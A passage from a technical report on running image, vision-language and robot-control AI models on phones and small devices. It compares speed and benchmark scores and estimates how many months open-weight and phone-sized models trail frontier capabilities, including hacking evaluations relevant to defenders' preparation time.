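| Bonsai Image 4B (May 2026) | about 4 billion | 512 pixels | Not given | 9.4 seconds | iPhone 17 Pro Max |

Bonsai takes 9.4 seconds and SnapGen 1.4 seconds, which makes Bonsai about 27 times as slow per pixel, even though Bonsai ran on a newer phone. Compression does little to close this gap. Reading 0.93 GB of weights takes only about 16 milliseconds at the 60 GB per second assumed earlier for a top-end phone. Most of the time presumably goes on arithmetic, because a network with ten times as many parameters needs far more calculations for each position in the picture. Storing the weights in fewer bits leaves the number of calculations about the same.

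PrismML reports that Bonsai ran up to 5.6 times as fast as the full-precision original on a Mac. The speedup may come from different software as well as smaller weights. There is no such comparison for the phone, because the original does not run on it.

Users have to wait, but the pictures should follow complicated instructions more closely. The evidence for this is a set of automatic scores.

### How testers score pictures

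The oldest common measure is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. An image-recognition network extracts features from many generated pictures and many real ones, and the score measures how different the two collections are. Lower is better. FID can't tell whether any one picture matches its prompt, so developers also use other tests:

- GenEval checks whether a picture contains the objects requested, in the right number, colours and positions.
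- DPG-Bench uses long, detailed prompts and checks how many of the details appear.
- HPSv3 is a model trained on people's choices between pictures, and it predicts which ones people would like.

PrismML used the last three. Higher is better on all of them:

| Model | Denoising network | GenEval | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B (original) | 7.75 GB | 0.819 | 0.853 | 12.84 |
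| Bonsai, weights of −1, 0 or +1 | 1.21 GB | 0.723 | 0.851 | 12.22 |
| Bonsai, weights of −1 or +1 | 0.93 GB | 0.671 | 0.822 | 11.15 |
| PixArt-Σ | 1.2 GB | 0.541 | 0.769 | 11.93 |
| SDXL | 5.14 GB | 0.300 | 0.740 | 10.05 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.72 GB | 0.396 | 0.601 | 4.20 |

PrismML says the smallest version of Bonsai keeps 88% of the original's performance. That figure averages a small loss on DPG-Bench with an 18% loss on GenEval, so the compressed model mostly gets worse at putting the right objects in the right places. PrismML also says Bonsai "substantially outperforms" models with a similar footprint. That is true of following prompts, but PixArt-Σ beats the smallest Bonsai on predicted human preference.

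The baseline scores also call for some caution. SDXL is newer and much larger than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and clearly beats it on two of the tests, but it scores lower on GenEval, perhaps because PrismML did not run SDXL with its best settings.

SnapGen is missing from the table. Chen and colleagues report that it beats SDXL on GenEval and DPG-Bench at about a seventh of the size, and they also asked people to compare pictures. Each team tested its own model against different rivals, so we can't tell from the two sets of results how much better Bonsai's pictures are than those of a small model designed for phones. The automatic scores also don't directly measure whether people would mistake a picture for a photograph, which matters most for a fake meant to deceive.

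### Editing and video

DreamLite uses the same network to generate and edit pictures, and both tasks take about the same time. *BlazeEdit* (2026) describes a model that only edits. Because this model starts from an existing picture, it can have fewer than the 0.5 to 1 billion parameters typical of earlier phone models that generate pictures from text.

Video is harder because each step must cover many frames. *CineMobile* (2026), which turns a still picture into a clip with camera movement, reviews how earlier phone systems handled this. SnapGen-V reduced generation to four steps. Mobile Video Diffusion lowered the resolution and cut the number of steps to nearly one. On-device Sora merged similar information from neighbouring frames and loaded parts of the model only when needed.

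These projects show that phones can edit pictures and generate short clips. But researchers can publish a method without publishing the weights, so a demonstration doesn't mean anyone can download the model. PrismML (2026) did announce open weights and code for Bonsai under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, along with an iPhone app, Bonsai Studio.

### Models that read pictures

Other models take a picture as input and generate text about it. Their speed depends on the same factors as a language model's, plus an extra stage at the start. In MiniCPM-V 4.6, a vision encoder with about 400 million parameters first turns the picture into a short series of tokens. A language model with 0.8 billion parameters then processes these tokens with the user's question and generates the answer. The encoder runs once per picture, however long the answer is.

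MiniCPM-V-4.6 comes from the Chinese company ModelBest and OpenBMB, the open-source community it works with. A version that outside developers adapted for Apple devices, described in CoreAI Model Zoo's *MiniCPM-V-4.6*, ran on an iPhone 17 Pro at 51.5 tokens per second. After the developers compressed the layer that scores possible next tokens, it reached 64 to 70, depending on the phone's temperature. This version shrinks each picture to 448 by 448 pixels and encodes it as 64 tokens. That is enough to suggest recipes from a photo of a fridge, but fine print may become unreadable. The original model can cut a large picture into slices and encode each one, which keeps more detail but takes more computation.

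ModelBest reports that this model also runs on Android phones costing around 1,000 yuan (roughly $140), at about 15 tokens per second. Ehsani and colleagues had found that cheap phones couldn't run their language models reliably, but most of those models were larger.

In October 2026, ModelBest released MiniCPM-V 4.7 in two sizes, 1B and 35B-A3B. The larger is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters that uses about three billion per token. The company says it runs at more than 13 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max using 3 GB of memory, according to IT之家's Chinese news report on the launch, *面壁智能发布端侧多模态大模型MiniCPM-V 4.7，3GB内存实现13+token/s解码* (2026). The 3 GB is the peak working memory. The weights take up about 15 GB and stay in the phone's storage (雁秋, *把350亿参数模型塞进手机，面壁只完成了第一步*, 2026).

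When the phone fetched each expert only after the router had picked it, the model generated three tokens per second, within the range Shams measured for another model of that size on the same type of phone. ModelBest sped this up by predicting the next layer's experts and reading them early, as Millie 2 also does. The predictions work because neighbouring layers receive very similar inputs. According to *端侧AI的普惠时代已开启* (张, 2026), more than 80% of these early reads were useful in most of the company's tests. The router still makes the final choice, so a wrong prediction slows the model but doesn't change the answer.

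ModelBest calls this "lossless", which is true only in the sense that the early reading doesn't affect the output. The company had already compressed the weights to roughly four bits each, which usually reduces quality somewhat. At a November briefing described in *对话面壁智能姚远* (辛, 2026), the company reported about 20 tokens per second on a newer iPhone and more than 30 with a revised version. It said the revision caused an almost negligible loss of accuracy, so the fastest version isn't lossless even in that sense.

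All the speeds for version 4.7 come from ModelBest and cover only writing the answer, not encoding the picture. At launch, 郑 listed heat and power use during long sessions among the open questions in *35B开源模型流畅跑上手机，面壁智能祭出LES提速*. ModelBest has since compared the power draw to that of a demanding mobile game and said that about a tenth of it is extra power used to move weights out of storage. 雁秋 writes that the larger model is so far aimed mainly at developers.

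### Filters in the apps

An image app can filter prompts, finished pictures, or both. PrismML's launch post and press release don't mention a filter in Bonsai Studio. The app may still have one, but people who run the weights in other software would avoid it. Filters matter because offenders have already used local image models to make sexual abuse imagery. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-V-4.6* page offers ready-made phone apps and disclaims liability for misuse, but it doesn't describe a filter either. That model only writes about pictures, so it can't produce such images.

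DreamLite's prepared prompts would restrict users more than most filters do. The developers chose them for speed, though, and are working on a smaller text encoder that would remove the limit. Even now, someone with the weights could encode a new prompt on a PC and copy the result to the phone.

Local software can also keep records. *Offline Ambient-Controlled Latent Diffusion* (Kalinowski, Morys-Magiera and Miłkowski, 2026) describes an Android app that generates pictures from the phone's light sensor instead of a typed prompt. The app saves the sensor reading, the random starting number and the software path used for every picture, so a researcher can later trace how it was made. But these records stay on the phone, and a user who doesn't want them can choose another program.

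Kalinowski and colleagues also note that most mobile image apps still send requests to cloud services, which can limit how many pictures each account makes. PrismML says the lack of such limits is an advantage of local generation, because people rarely get the picture they want on the first try. At 9.4 seconds per picture, a phone could make about 380 an hour if heat didn't slow it down, but PrismML published no heat or battery measurements with the launch.

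## Trend data on how soon strong models reach phones

By November 2026, a phone could run a language model that fixes about three-quarters of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified. A frontier model on its developer's servers had reached that level about a year earlier. This lag gives a rough idea of how long governments and security teams have to prepare before a new ability reaches private devices.

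### How to measure a lag

To measure a lag, a researcher picks a test and a score, finds the date a frontier model first reached that score, and then finds the date a model that fits the device in question reached it:

lag = date the device's model reached the score − date a frontier model first reached it

If a frontier model first scored 60% in January and a phone model did so in October, the lag is nine months. One pair of dates gives only one lag, so researchers usually compare many scores or fit trend lines. The method covers only abilities that small models already have, so nobody can yet measure how long phone models will take to match today's best score.

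### Models that fit a gaming PC

In 2025, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated how far models that fit on one gaming graphics card lag behind the best models overall. The card it used, the RTX 5090, cost under $2,500 and had 32 GB of memory. Epoch calculated that the card could hold about 40 billion parameters at roughly 4 bits each, after leaving memory for stored results and other software. It drew one trend line through the best scores of models that fitted such cards and another through the best scores of any model, then measured the average time between the lines.

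| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The three shorter lags are not independent, because the index includes the other two tests. The longest lag comes from LM Arena, the only measure based on people's votes instead of fixed questions with known answers. This fits Epoch AI's warning that small open-weight models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. But the small models were also catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

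Small models have continued to do well on such indexes. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, which is within the size limit for that card, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. It tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, a hosted OpenAI model, and was one point behind GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models of any size.

### Open-weight models of any size

In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated how far the best open-weight models trailed the frontier, regardless of the hardware needed to run them. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better than it. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

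The result depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better". Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they instead required its main score to be higher, the average gap rose to six months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

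*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far individual releases lagged, using a different combined score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. It counted the days from when a hosted model first matched or beat a score to when an open-weight model with that score became available to download. Several leading releases trailed by roughly two to six months, including Llama 3.1 405B (71 days), DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) and Amazon Ergo (175 days), which was released on 1 December 2026.

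The best open-weight model on that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka put it at 93 days behind by 3 December. The gap had grown by a day every day because no open-weight model had overtaken it. A model's lag is therefore shortest at release. Edwards and Emberson's daily average includes the waiting time between releases.

Neither estimate is very informative about phones, because the leading open-weight models are far too large for them. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up about 550 GB at 4 bits each.

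### The dispute over public benchmarks

Most of these scores come from public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on similar questions, or by accident on the questions themselves, without improving its other work as much. Edwards and Emberson write that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones.

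In 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. If the private figures are right, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The private figures may be too high, though. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. Some "private" tests are also only partly private. OpenAI had access to material from one, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and this could have raised the scores of OpenAI's models and made the gap look larger. These problems could explain some of the difference, but nobody has measured how much.

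### A worked example for phones

Millie 2, released in November 2026, scored 77.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 91.9% on GPQA Diamond in Krause's tests, which simulated the phone on other hardware.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, according to the online course Brain Drip, and was released on 24 November 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Millie 2 followed 11 to 12 months later with a score of 77.4%. Another model may have passed 77.4% before Claude Opus 4.5 did, so the lag on this test is at least 11 months.

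An open-weight model reached the same level much sooner, but it wasn't one that fitted a phone:

| Date | Model | SWE-bench Verified | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Its provider's servers |
| By February 2026 | MiniMax M2.5, open-weight, 230 billion parameters | 80.2% | Servers or other machines with a large memory |
| November 2026 | Millie 2, open-weight, 177 billion parameters | 77.4% | A top-end phone |

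This ability reached open weights in about three months and a phone after about another nine months. Most of the delay in this example therefore came from fitting a strong open-weight model onto a small device.

The GPQA Diamond lag is harder to determine. In the data for Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, the highest frontier score is 87%, which Grok 4 reached in July 2025, and the newest model dates from early August. If the data include every leading model of that time, the frontier passed 91.9% after early August, so Millie 2's lag on this test was under 16 months.

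Both lags are also imprecise because the tests are small. With 198 questions in one and 500 tasks in the other, chance alone could easily move Millie 2's score by about two percentage points. Successive frontier models score close together near the top of a test, so two points can change the date of the matching model by months.

An earlier comparison gives a much longer lag. The investor Tunguz wrote in April 2026 that Google's Gemma 4 E4B matched GPT-4o on a phone 23 months after GPT-4o came out, citing a test of short programming tasks. The two comparisons use different tests, and Gemma 4 E4B is a much smaller model that needs no elaborate streaming from storage, so they don't show that the phone lag halved between April and November.

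### Why the real lag may be longer

Both of Millie 2's scores come from public benchmarks. If those understate its lag as much as the private benchmarks suggest they do for open-weight models in general, the actual lag would be almost two years instead of one. This is a rough guess, since Krause reported no private benchmark results.

Speed also matters, because a benchmark usually counts whether a model solved a task, even if it would take a phone all night. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt at hacking a simulated corporate network. An iPhone 18 Pro running Millie 2 processed long text at about 61 tokens per second, so reading 100 million tokens would take about 19 days. Writing them would take far longer, although a program could save time by reusing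 earlier results. A phone may therefore match a frontier model's score on short questions long before it is practical for a long attack.

The lag also depends on which phones are counted. Krause used top-end phones, but most people will get the same capability only when they replace their phones or when someone makes a smaller model that is equally good. The lag until the first phone can run a model matters most for a determined person, who will buy that phone. Casual misuse depends more on when typical phones can run it.

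The starting date can also be too late because, as Raschka points out, labs may reach a score with private models before they release anything. That makes the technical lag longer but gives outsiders no extra time unless the lab tells them what it has found.

### What the lag means for preparation

The lag is the time between when evaluators find a dangerous ability in a hosted frontier model and when people can get a similar ability from a model without a provider's controls. AISI calls this "preparation time", during which defenders can use the strongest hosted models to find and fix weaknesses first.

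AISI compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on the simulated corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used few such simulations and none had active defenders.

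Other evaluators broadly agree. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the best closed US models. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

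For serious attacks, these lags are more useful than the phone lag, because a criminal group can rent servers or buy a powerful computer. The extra months before a model reaches phones, about nine in the SWE-bench example, matter mainly where a cloud company would have noticed the misuse or the cost of hardware would have put people off.

Defenders also have to get fixes to users before the lag ends, because fixing a fault is of little help to people whose software hasn't updated. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

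A lag measured from a model's release also overstates how much time defenders have if evaluators discover the danger after release. If the lag is four months and evaluators take two months to discover the danger, defenders have two months left.

### Why the trend is hard to project

Researchers disagree about whether the gap for open-weight models has been growing or shrinking, and the answer seems to depend on the choice of tests. On the 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. But yaroslavvb used a single combined index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and found that the gap peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024 and later fell as low as 2.2 months.

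Extrapolating from one set of tests can also give an implausible answer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. It reported that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That would require companies to give away better models than anyone sells, so one of the rates will probably change first.

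The lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier moves. Edwards and Emberson found an average gap of eight points on their index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so an eight-point gap equals about seven months. Models without reasoning advanced by six points a year, and at that pace the same gap would equal 16 months. If frontier progress speeds up, the lag can shrink even though open-weight models are no closer in ability, and defenders get less time.

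Better training methods should keep bringing strong models within reach of smaller developers. Epoch AI estimates that reaching a given ability takes about a sixth as much training compute each year as it did the year before, which also weakens any legal threshold set at a fixed amount of compute. But training with less compute doesn't by itself make a model small enough for a phone. Part of the recent progress on phones came from the one-time switch to weight streaming, so the next gains may come more slowly.

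Establishing a trend for phones would require testing many models in the same way over several years. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* is a start. It tests 39 small models on five benchmarks and measures their speed on an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra. But it excludes models larger than 8 GB in total, such as Millie 2, so it would not measure progress that comes from streaming.

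Future lags also depend on whether companies keep publishing their strongest models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability. If a company stopped releasing weights because it couldn't earn enough from them, the lag would lengthen, and past benchmark scores don't predict that decision. AISI likewise cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

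## Trials of AI models that control robots

Open-weight models can also control robots, and in 2026 two research teams measured how fast several of them ran on computers small enough for a robot to carry. The best models usually succeed at tasks they were trained on. But when researchers moved the objects slightly in a simulator, some models that had scored above 90% failed every time.

### Two ways to connect a language model to a robot

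In one approach, engineers write a set of fixed skills, such as "find an object", "move the gripper" and "close the gripper", and describe them to the language model. The model then makes a plan or writes a short program that calls the skills in order, but it never controls the motors directly. To put a cup in the sink, the program might find the cup, move the gripper to it, close the gripper, find the sink, move the gripper there and let go.

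*A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Code as Policies, in which a language model wrote Python programs from a list of available skills. Some later systems run their program, check what went wrong and rewrite it. A few also save programs that worked and try out several versions of a new one. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, a recent hosted model for this kind of work, interprets video, calls other tools and coordinates several robots (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

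A person can read such a program before the robot runs it. The robot can do only what its skills allow, so whoever supplies the skills has some control over its use, at least until the owner writes new ones. But a robot can't fold a shirt if nobody has written a skill for folding.

In the other approach, a vision-language-action model outputs movements directly, so nobody has to program each skill. But there is usually no readable plan to check and no list of skills that a supplier could restrict.

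Developers now build systems that can both call a vision-language-action model and write code. In November 2026, the Chinese company SenseTime released SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B, an open-weight model that selects between the two methods for each task. According to DoNews' *商汤发布机器人视觉语言模型SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B正式版* (2026), it averaged 34.7 points on RoboDojo, a simulated test, and beat OpenAI's hosted GPT-6 Astra.

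### From camera image to movement

A vision-language-action model repeats the same cycle for as long as the robot works:

1. The robot sends it one or more camera images, the instruction and usually the current positions of the robot's joints.
2. A pretrained vision-language network turns this input into numbers that represent the scene and the task.
3. An action head, often a much smaller network, turns those numbers into movements.
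4. The robot carries out the movements and takes new pictures.

Most recent models for robot arms produce a chunk, a fixed-length sequence of future movements. Kadam and Parsa write it as

A = [a₁, a₂, …, a_H]

where each a is one movement and H is the number of movements in the chunk. For an arm, one movement may be seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

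Some action heads use discrete tokens. The developer divides the range of each number into small intervals and gives each interval its own token, so the model can write movements the way a language model writes text. This is simple but slow, because a movement described by seven numbers takes seven steps. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2027) found that one movement from OpenVLA, which works this way, took 210 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. The six steps after the first token took two-thirds of that time. A revised version, OpenVLA-OFT, calculates a whole chunk of movements at once and produces movements about 26 times as fast.

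Other action heads use diffusion, which starts from a chunk of random numbers. In flow matching, a closely related method, the model learns which way to shift each number so that the chunk gradually becomes a plausible movement. Both kinds of model typically take four to ten steps.

Diffusion and flow matching are useful when a task has several good solutions. If half the training recordings show an arm passing to the left of a bottle and half show it passing to the right, a model that learned the average would move the arm into the bottle, while a diffusion model can produce one path or the other.

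### How a slow model steers a fast robot

Suppose a robot's joints need 50 commands a second, but the model takes 0.4 seconds for each computation. Producing one movement at a time would give the robot only 2.5 commands a second, and it would move in jerks. If the model instead produces a chunk of 50 movements, one computation covers a full second.

To avoid a pause between chunks, the control program has to start the next computation while the robot is still moving:

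movements left when the computation starts = computation time × commands per second = 0.4 × 50 = 20

The program therefore takes a new picture after the 30th movement, and the next chunk arrives just as the robot finishes the 50th. This way, the joints get 50 commands a second even though the model runs only once a second.

The drawback is that the robot acts on old pictures. The picture used for the new chunk is 0.4 seconds old at the first movement and almost 1.4 seconds old at the last. If someone moves the cup in the meantime, the robot reaches for the wrong place.

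The new chunk of movements may also not fit the end of the old one, which makes the arm jump. Real-Time Chunking prevents this. According to Kadam and Parsa, the method keeps the movements the robot will make before the new chunk is ready and has the model fill in the rest to follow smoothly from them. It works with existing diffusion and flow-matching models without retraining.

Jung and colleagues measured the effect of acting on old pictures in 43,200 simulated runs with four models. Each model started computing its next chunk of actions when 10%, 25% or 50% of the current chunk remained. An earlier start leaves more time to compute, so the robot can move faster, but it bases the next actions on an older picture. Going from 10% to 50% let robots finish up to 3.9 times as fast, but success rates fell by as much as 56 percentage points. On the RTX 4090, success rates fell by 15 to 20 points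 for two of the models and by 31 to 49 for the other two.

Many simulators pause the simulated world while the model computes, which hides the effect of the delay. The success rate in such a test may therefore be higher than the model would achieve on a robot that has to keep moving.

### From RT-2 to SmolVLA

Google's RT-2 introduced the term "vision-language-action model" in 2023. RT-2 needed a cloud service to run, but several models released over the next two years could run on a single graphics card. Most of the figures below come from Kadam and Parsa.

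| Model | Parameters | Training data for movement | Weights | Where its developers ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (July 2023) | up to 55 billion | recordings from one type of robot | closed | cloud service, 1 to 3 times a second |
| OpenVLA (June 2024) | 7 billion | 970,000 recordings from many laboratories | open | RTX 4090, about 6 times a second |
| π0, or pi-zero (October 2024) | 3.3 billion | about 10,000 hours from seven robot set-ups, plus public data | open | RTX 4090, 73 milliseconds per chunk |
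| GR00T N1 (March 2025) | 2.2 billion | humanoid robots, human video, simulation and AI-generated video | open | L40 data-centre processor, 64 milliseconds per chunk |
| SmolVLA (June 2025) | 0.45 billion | 22,900 recordings shared by hobbyists and researchers | open | designed for consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors |

GR00T N1, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses two networks. A vision-language network interprets the scene 10 times a second, and an action head outputs 120 movements a second.

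Google used a different design for Gemini Robotics in March 2025. It kept the large network in the cloud and put a small action head on the robot, which together allowed 50 commands a second. In June 2025 the company announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, which runs entirely on the robot. Google gave it to selected testers but did not publish the model's size or its weights, which it also did not publish for Gemini Nano on phones.

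### The models of 2026

In 2026, several developers used much more data, partly because they no longer depend on people steering robots by hand. GR00T N1.7 has three billion parameters and was trained on 20,000 hours of video people recorded from their own point of view. NVIDIA trained the model's successor, GR00T 2, on 100,000 hours of such video plus other human and robot data, and released it as an open model in November (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). The Chinese delivery company Meituan used 15,060 hours of recordings from 12 types of robot for Meituan-Robotics-0, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026).

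GR00T 2 belongs to a newer family called world-action models. These usually start from a model that generates video, and they learn to predict both what the camera will see next and how the robot should move. They tend to be better at predicting how objects move but worse at understanding language. Some are very large. Praxis-1, which the video company Runway released in November, has 27 billion parameters. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026) reports that its weights are free for commercial use.

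Not all developers are becoming more open. Physical Intelligence, a US company, lets people download its model π0 and the successor, π0.5. But *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a hosted service for the company's latest models, in which customers upload their data and connect their robots to the company's servers. The company could cut off those customers, but it could not stop people who have already downloaded π0.5 from running it.

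Google's Gemini Robotics 2 controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips", according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the model's dexterity still lags. Google followed it in November with a new version, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as more dexterous and reliable.

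### Speed on a robot's own computer

The desktop and data-centre processors in most developers' tests use too much power for many mobile robots. Two teams have now tested complete models on the kind of computer a robot can carry. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs*, timed π0 on five processors:

| Processor | Memory | Price | Time per chunk |
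|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | $3,500 | 102 milliseconds |
| Jetson Thor | 128 GB | $3,400 | 246 milliseconds |
| Intel Arc B60 Pro | 24 GB | $599 | 307 milliseconds |
| Huawei Ascend 310P | 48 GB | $1,030 | 818 milliseconds |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | $1,999 | 921 milliseconds |

The two Jetsons are NVIDIA's computers for robots. The Intel card was three times as fast as the Orin at less than a third of the price, but it used more than three times as much energy. The extra energy use matters less for an arm bolted to a table than for a robot that runs on a battery.

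Jung and colleagues found similar limits with four other models, which ran 2.5 to 8.5 times a second on the RTX 4090 but 0.4 to 3.3 times a second on the Orin. Tasks that involve pressing, inserting or sliding something need about 30 commands a second. When the next computation started halfway through each chunk of commands, GR00T N1.6 could supply about 26 commands a second on the Orin and π0.5 about seven. Success also fell most at this setting.

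A model with fewer parameters can be slower than a larger one. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Diffusion Policy, an older and smaller robot model than π0, ran more slowly because it needed 100 steps to remove the noise, compared with four for π0.

In π0, arithmetic speed mainly limits the vision-language network, as it does when a language model reads a prompt. Memory speed mainly limits the action head, which has to fetch its weights again at every step, as a language model does when it writes. The action head took about twice as long to run as the much larger vision-language network.

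Better software can recover some of the lost speed. Zhou and colleagues reused results between steps and ran the two parts at the same time. This made models up to 2.9 times as fast on graphics processors and six times as fast on dedicated AI chips, while success rates fell only slightly.

### Smaller models, and whether they would fit on a phone

The memory formula for language models also works for robot models. The table counts only the weights:

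| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | 0.9 GB | 0.2 GB |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | 6.6 GB | 1.7 GB |
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Praxis-1 | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |

An app can use roughly 6 GB of memory on a 12 GB iPhone. SmolVLA would fit in that without compression, and π0 and OpenVLA would fit if compressed. Praxis-1 would have to stream weights from storage or use far fewer bits per weight.

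Compression affects some robot models much more than others. *Embodied.cpp* (2026), which presents software for running these models on robots, compares three of them with their original versions. The figures below are for 4-bit weights:

| Model | Memory, compared with the original | Success, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30% | 70% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 38% | 96% |
| HY-VLA | 23% | 99% |

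At 6 bits, π0.5 used 35% of its original memory and kept 93% of its success rate. Anyone running π0.5 on a small device would therefore do better to accept a slightly larger file.

A developer can also shrink a model by removing parts of it. In December 2026, the company Multiverse Computing announced two versions of π0.5 that it had shrunk by 60%. They run on a Jetson Orin Nano Super with 8 GB of memory, which was too little for the original. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* gives the company's scores on one benchmark as 30.8% for a shrunken version and 20.5% for the original. The gain may come from further training, and probably not from the smaller size.

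Others design small models from the start. AnolisVLA has 0.47 billion parameters and replaces attention with a method whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the input. Takagi, Kambara and colleagues (2026) report in *AnolisVLA* that it beat π0.5 by 21 percentage points when a physical robot moved around and handled household objects, and ran about three times as fast. *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaVA-VLA, which has 0.5 billion parameters and can be trained and run on consumer graphics cards. Its developers skipped the usual training on huge collections of robot data and instead used recordings close to the intended tasks.

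Many of these models would therefore fit in a phone's memory, but they might run too slowly. The action head of π0.5 has about 300 million parameters, or 0.6 GB at 16 bits, and Jung and colleagues ran it for ten steps per chunk. At the 60 GB per second assumed earlier for a top-end phone, reading those weights ten times takes a tenth of a second, and the much larger vision-language network would add to that. π0.5 was already slow on the Orin, whose memory is more than three times as fast as the phone's. A phone running a small model might control a slow tabletop robot, but probably not one that has to react quickly.

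### Success on physical robots

Google tested RT-2 in about 6,000 attempts on physical robots. In situations its robot training data didn't cover, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. Both models were trained on the same kind of robot data, so the improvement suggests that knowledge from web pictures and text carries over to movement.

OpenVLA's developers compared it with RT-2-X, a closed Google model with 55 billion parameters, on 29 tasks and two types of robot. On one type, OpenVLA succeeded in 120 of 170 attempts and RT-2-X in 86. On the other, OpenVLA succeeded in 51 of 60 attempts and RT-2-X in 47. The first gap is too large to be explained by chance, but the second could easily be due to chance.

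Robot trials often include only a few attempts, because a person usually has to put the objects back after each one. If a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. With so few attempts, a difference of 10 or 20 points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

Percentages are even harder to interpret without the number of attempts. Docca reports that GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without any demonstrations of them. A model that succeeds only 15% of the time would also complete about 80% of its tasks at least once if it had ten tries at each. Docca doesn't say how many tries GR00T 2 had, or whether the tests used physical robots.

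NVIDIA's other two figures for GR00T 2 are more informative. Average success was 71% after one demonstration of each task and 95% after five. If these results hold up on physical robots, someone with a suitable robot could teach it a new task in minutes. That would be useful in a factory, but would also make it easier to teach a robot something its maker never intended.

Most other recent trials cover only a few tasks. 凤凰网's *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026) describes three tasks for NEO-VLA, whose main network has two billion parameters: placing a tennis ball on a can, stacking tape and a ball, and standing a can upright inside a roll of tape. After 50 demonstrations of each task, NEO-VLA did about as well as π0.5.

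Robots that have to move around face harder conditions. Kadam and Parsa report that WholeBodyVLA achieved 78% average success on a humanoid, compared with 64% for a system made of separate modules. In another trial, a robot navigated among pedestrians using a large model on a remote computer and a small one on board. It reached its goal without a collision in 85% of attempts, a much better result than competing systems achieved but far too low for a robot on a busy pavement.

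### New objects, new rooms and simulators

A robot can succeed by learning what a task requires or by memorising the movements that worked in training. Researchers have to change the scene to find out which it has done.

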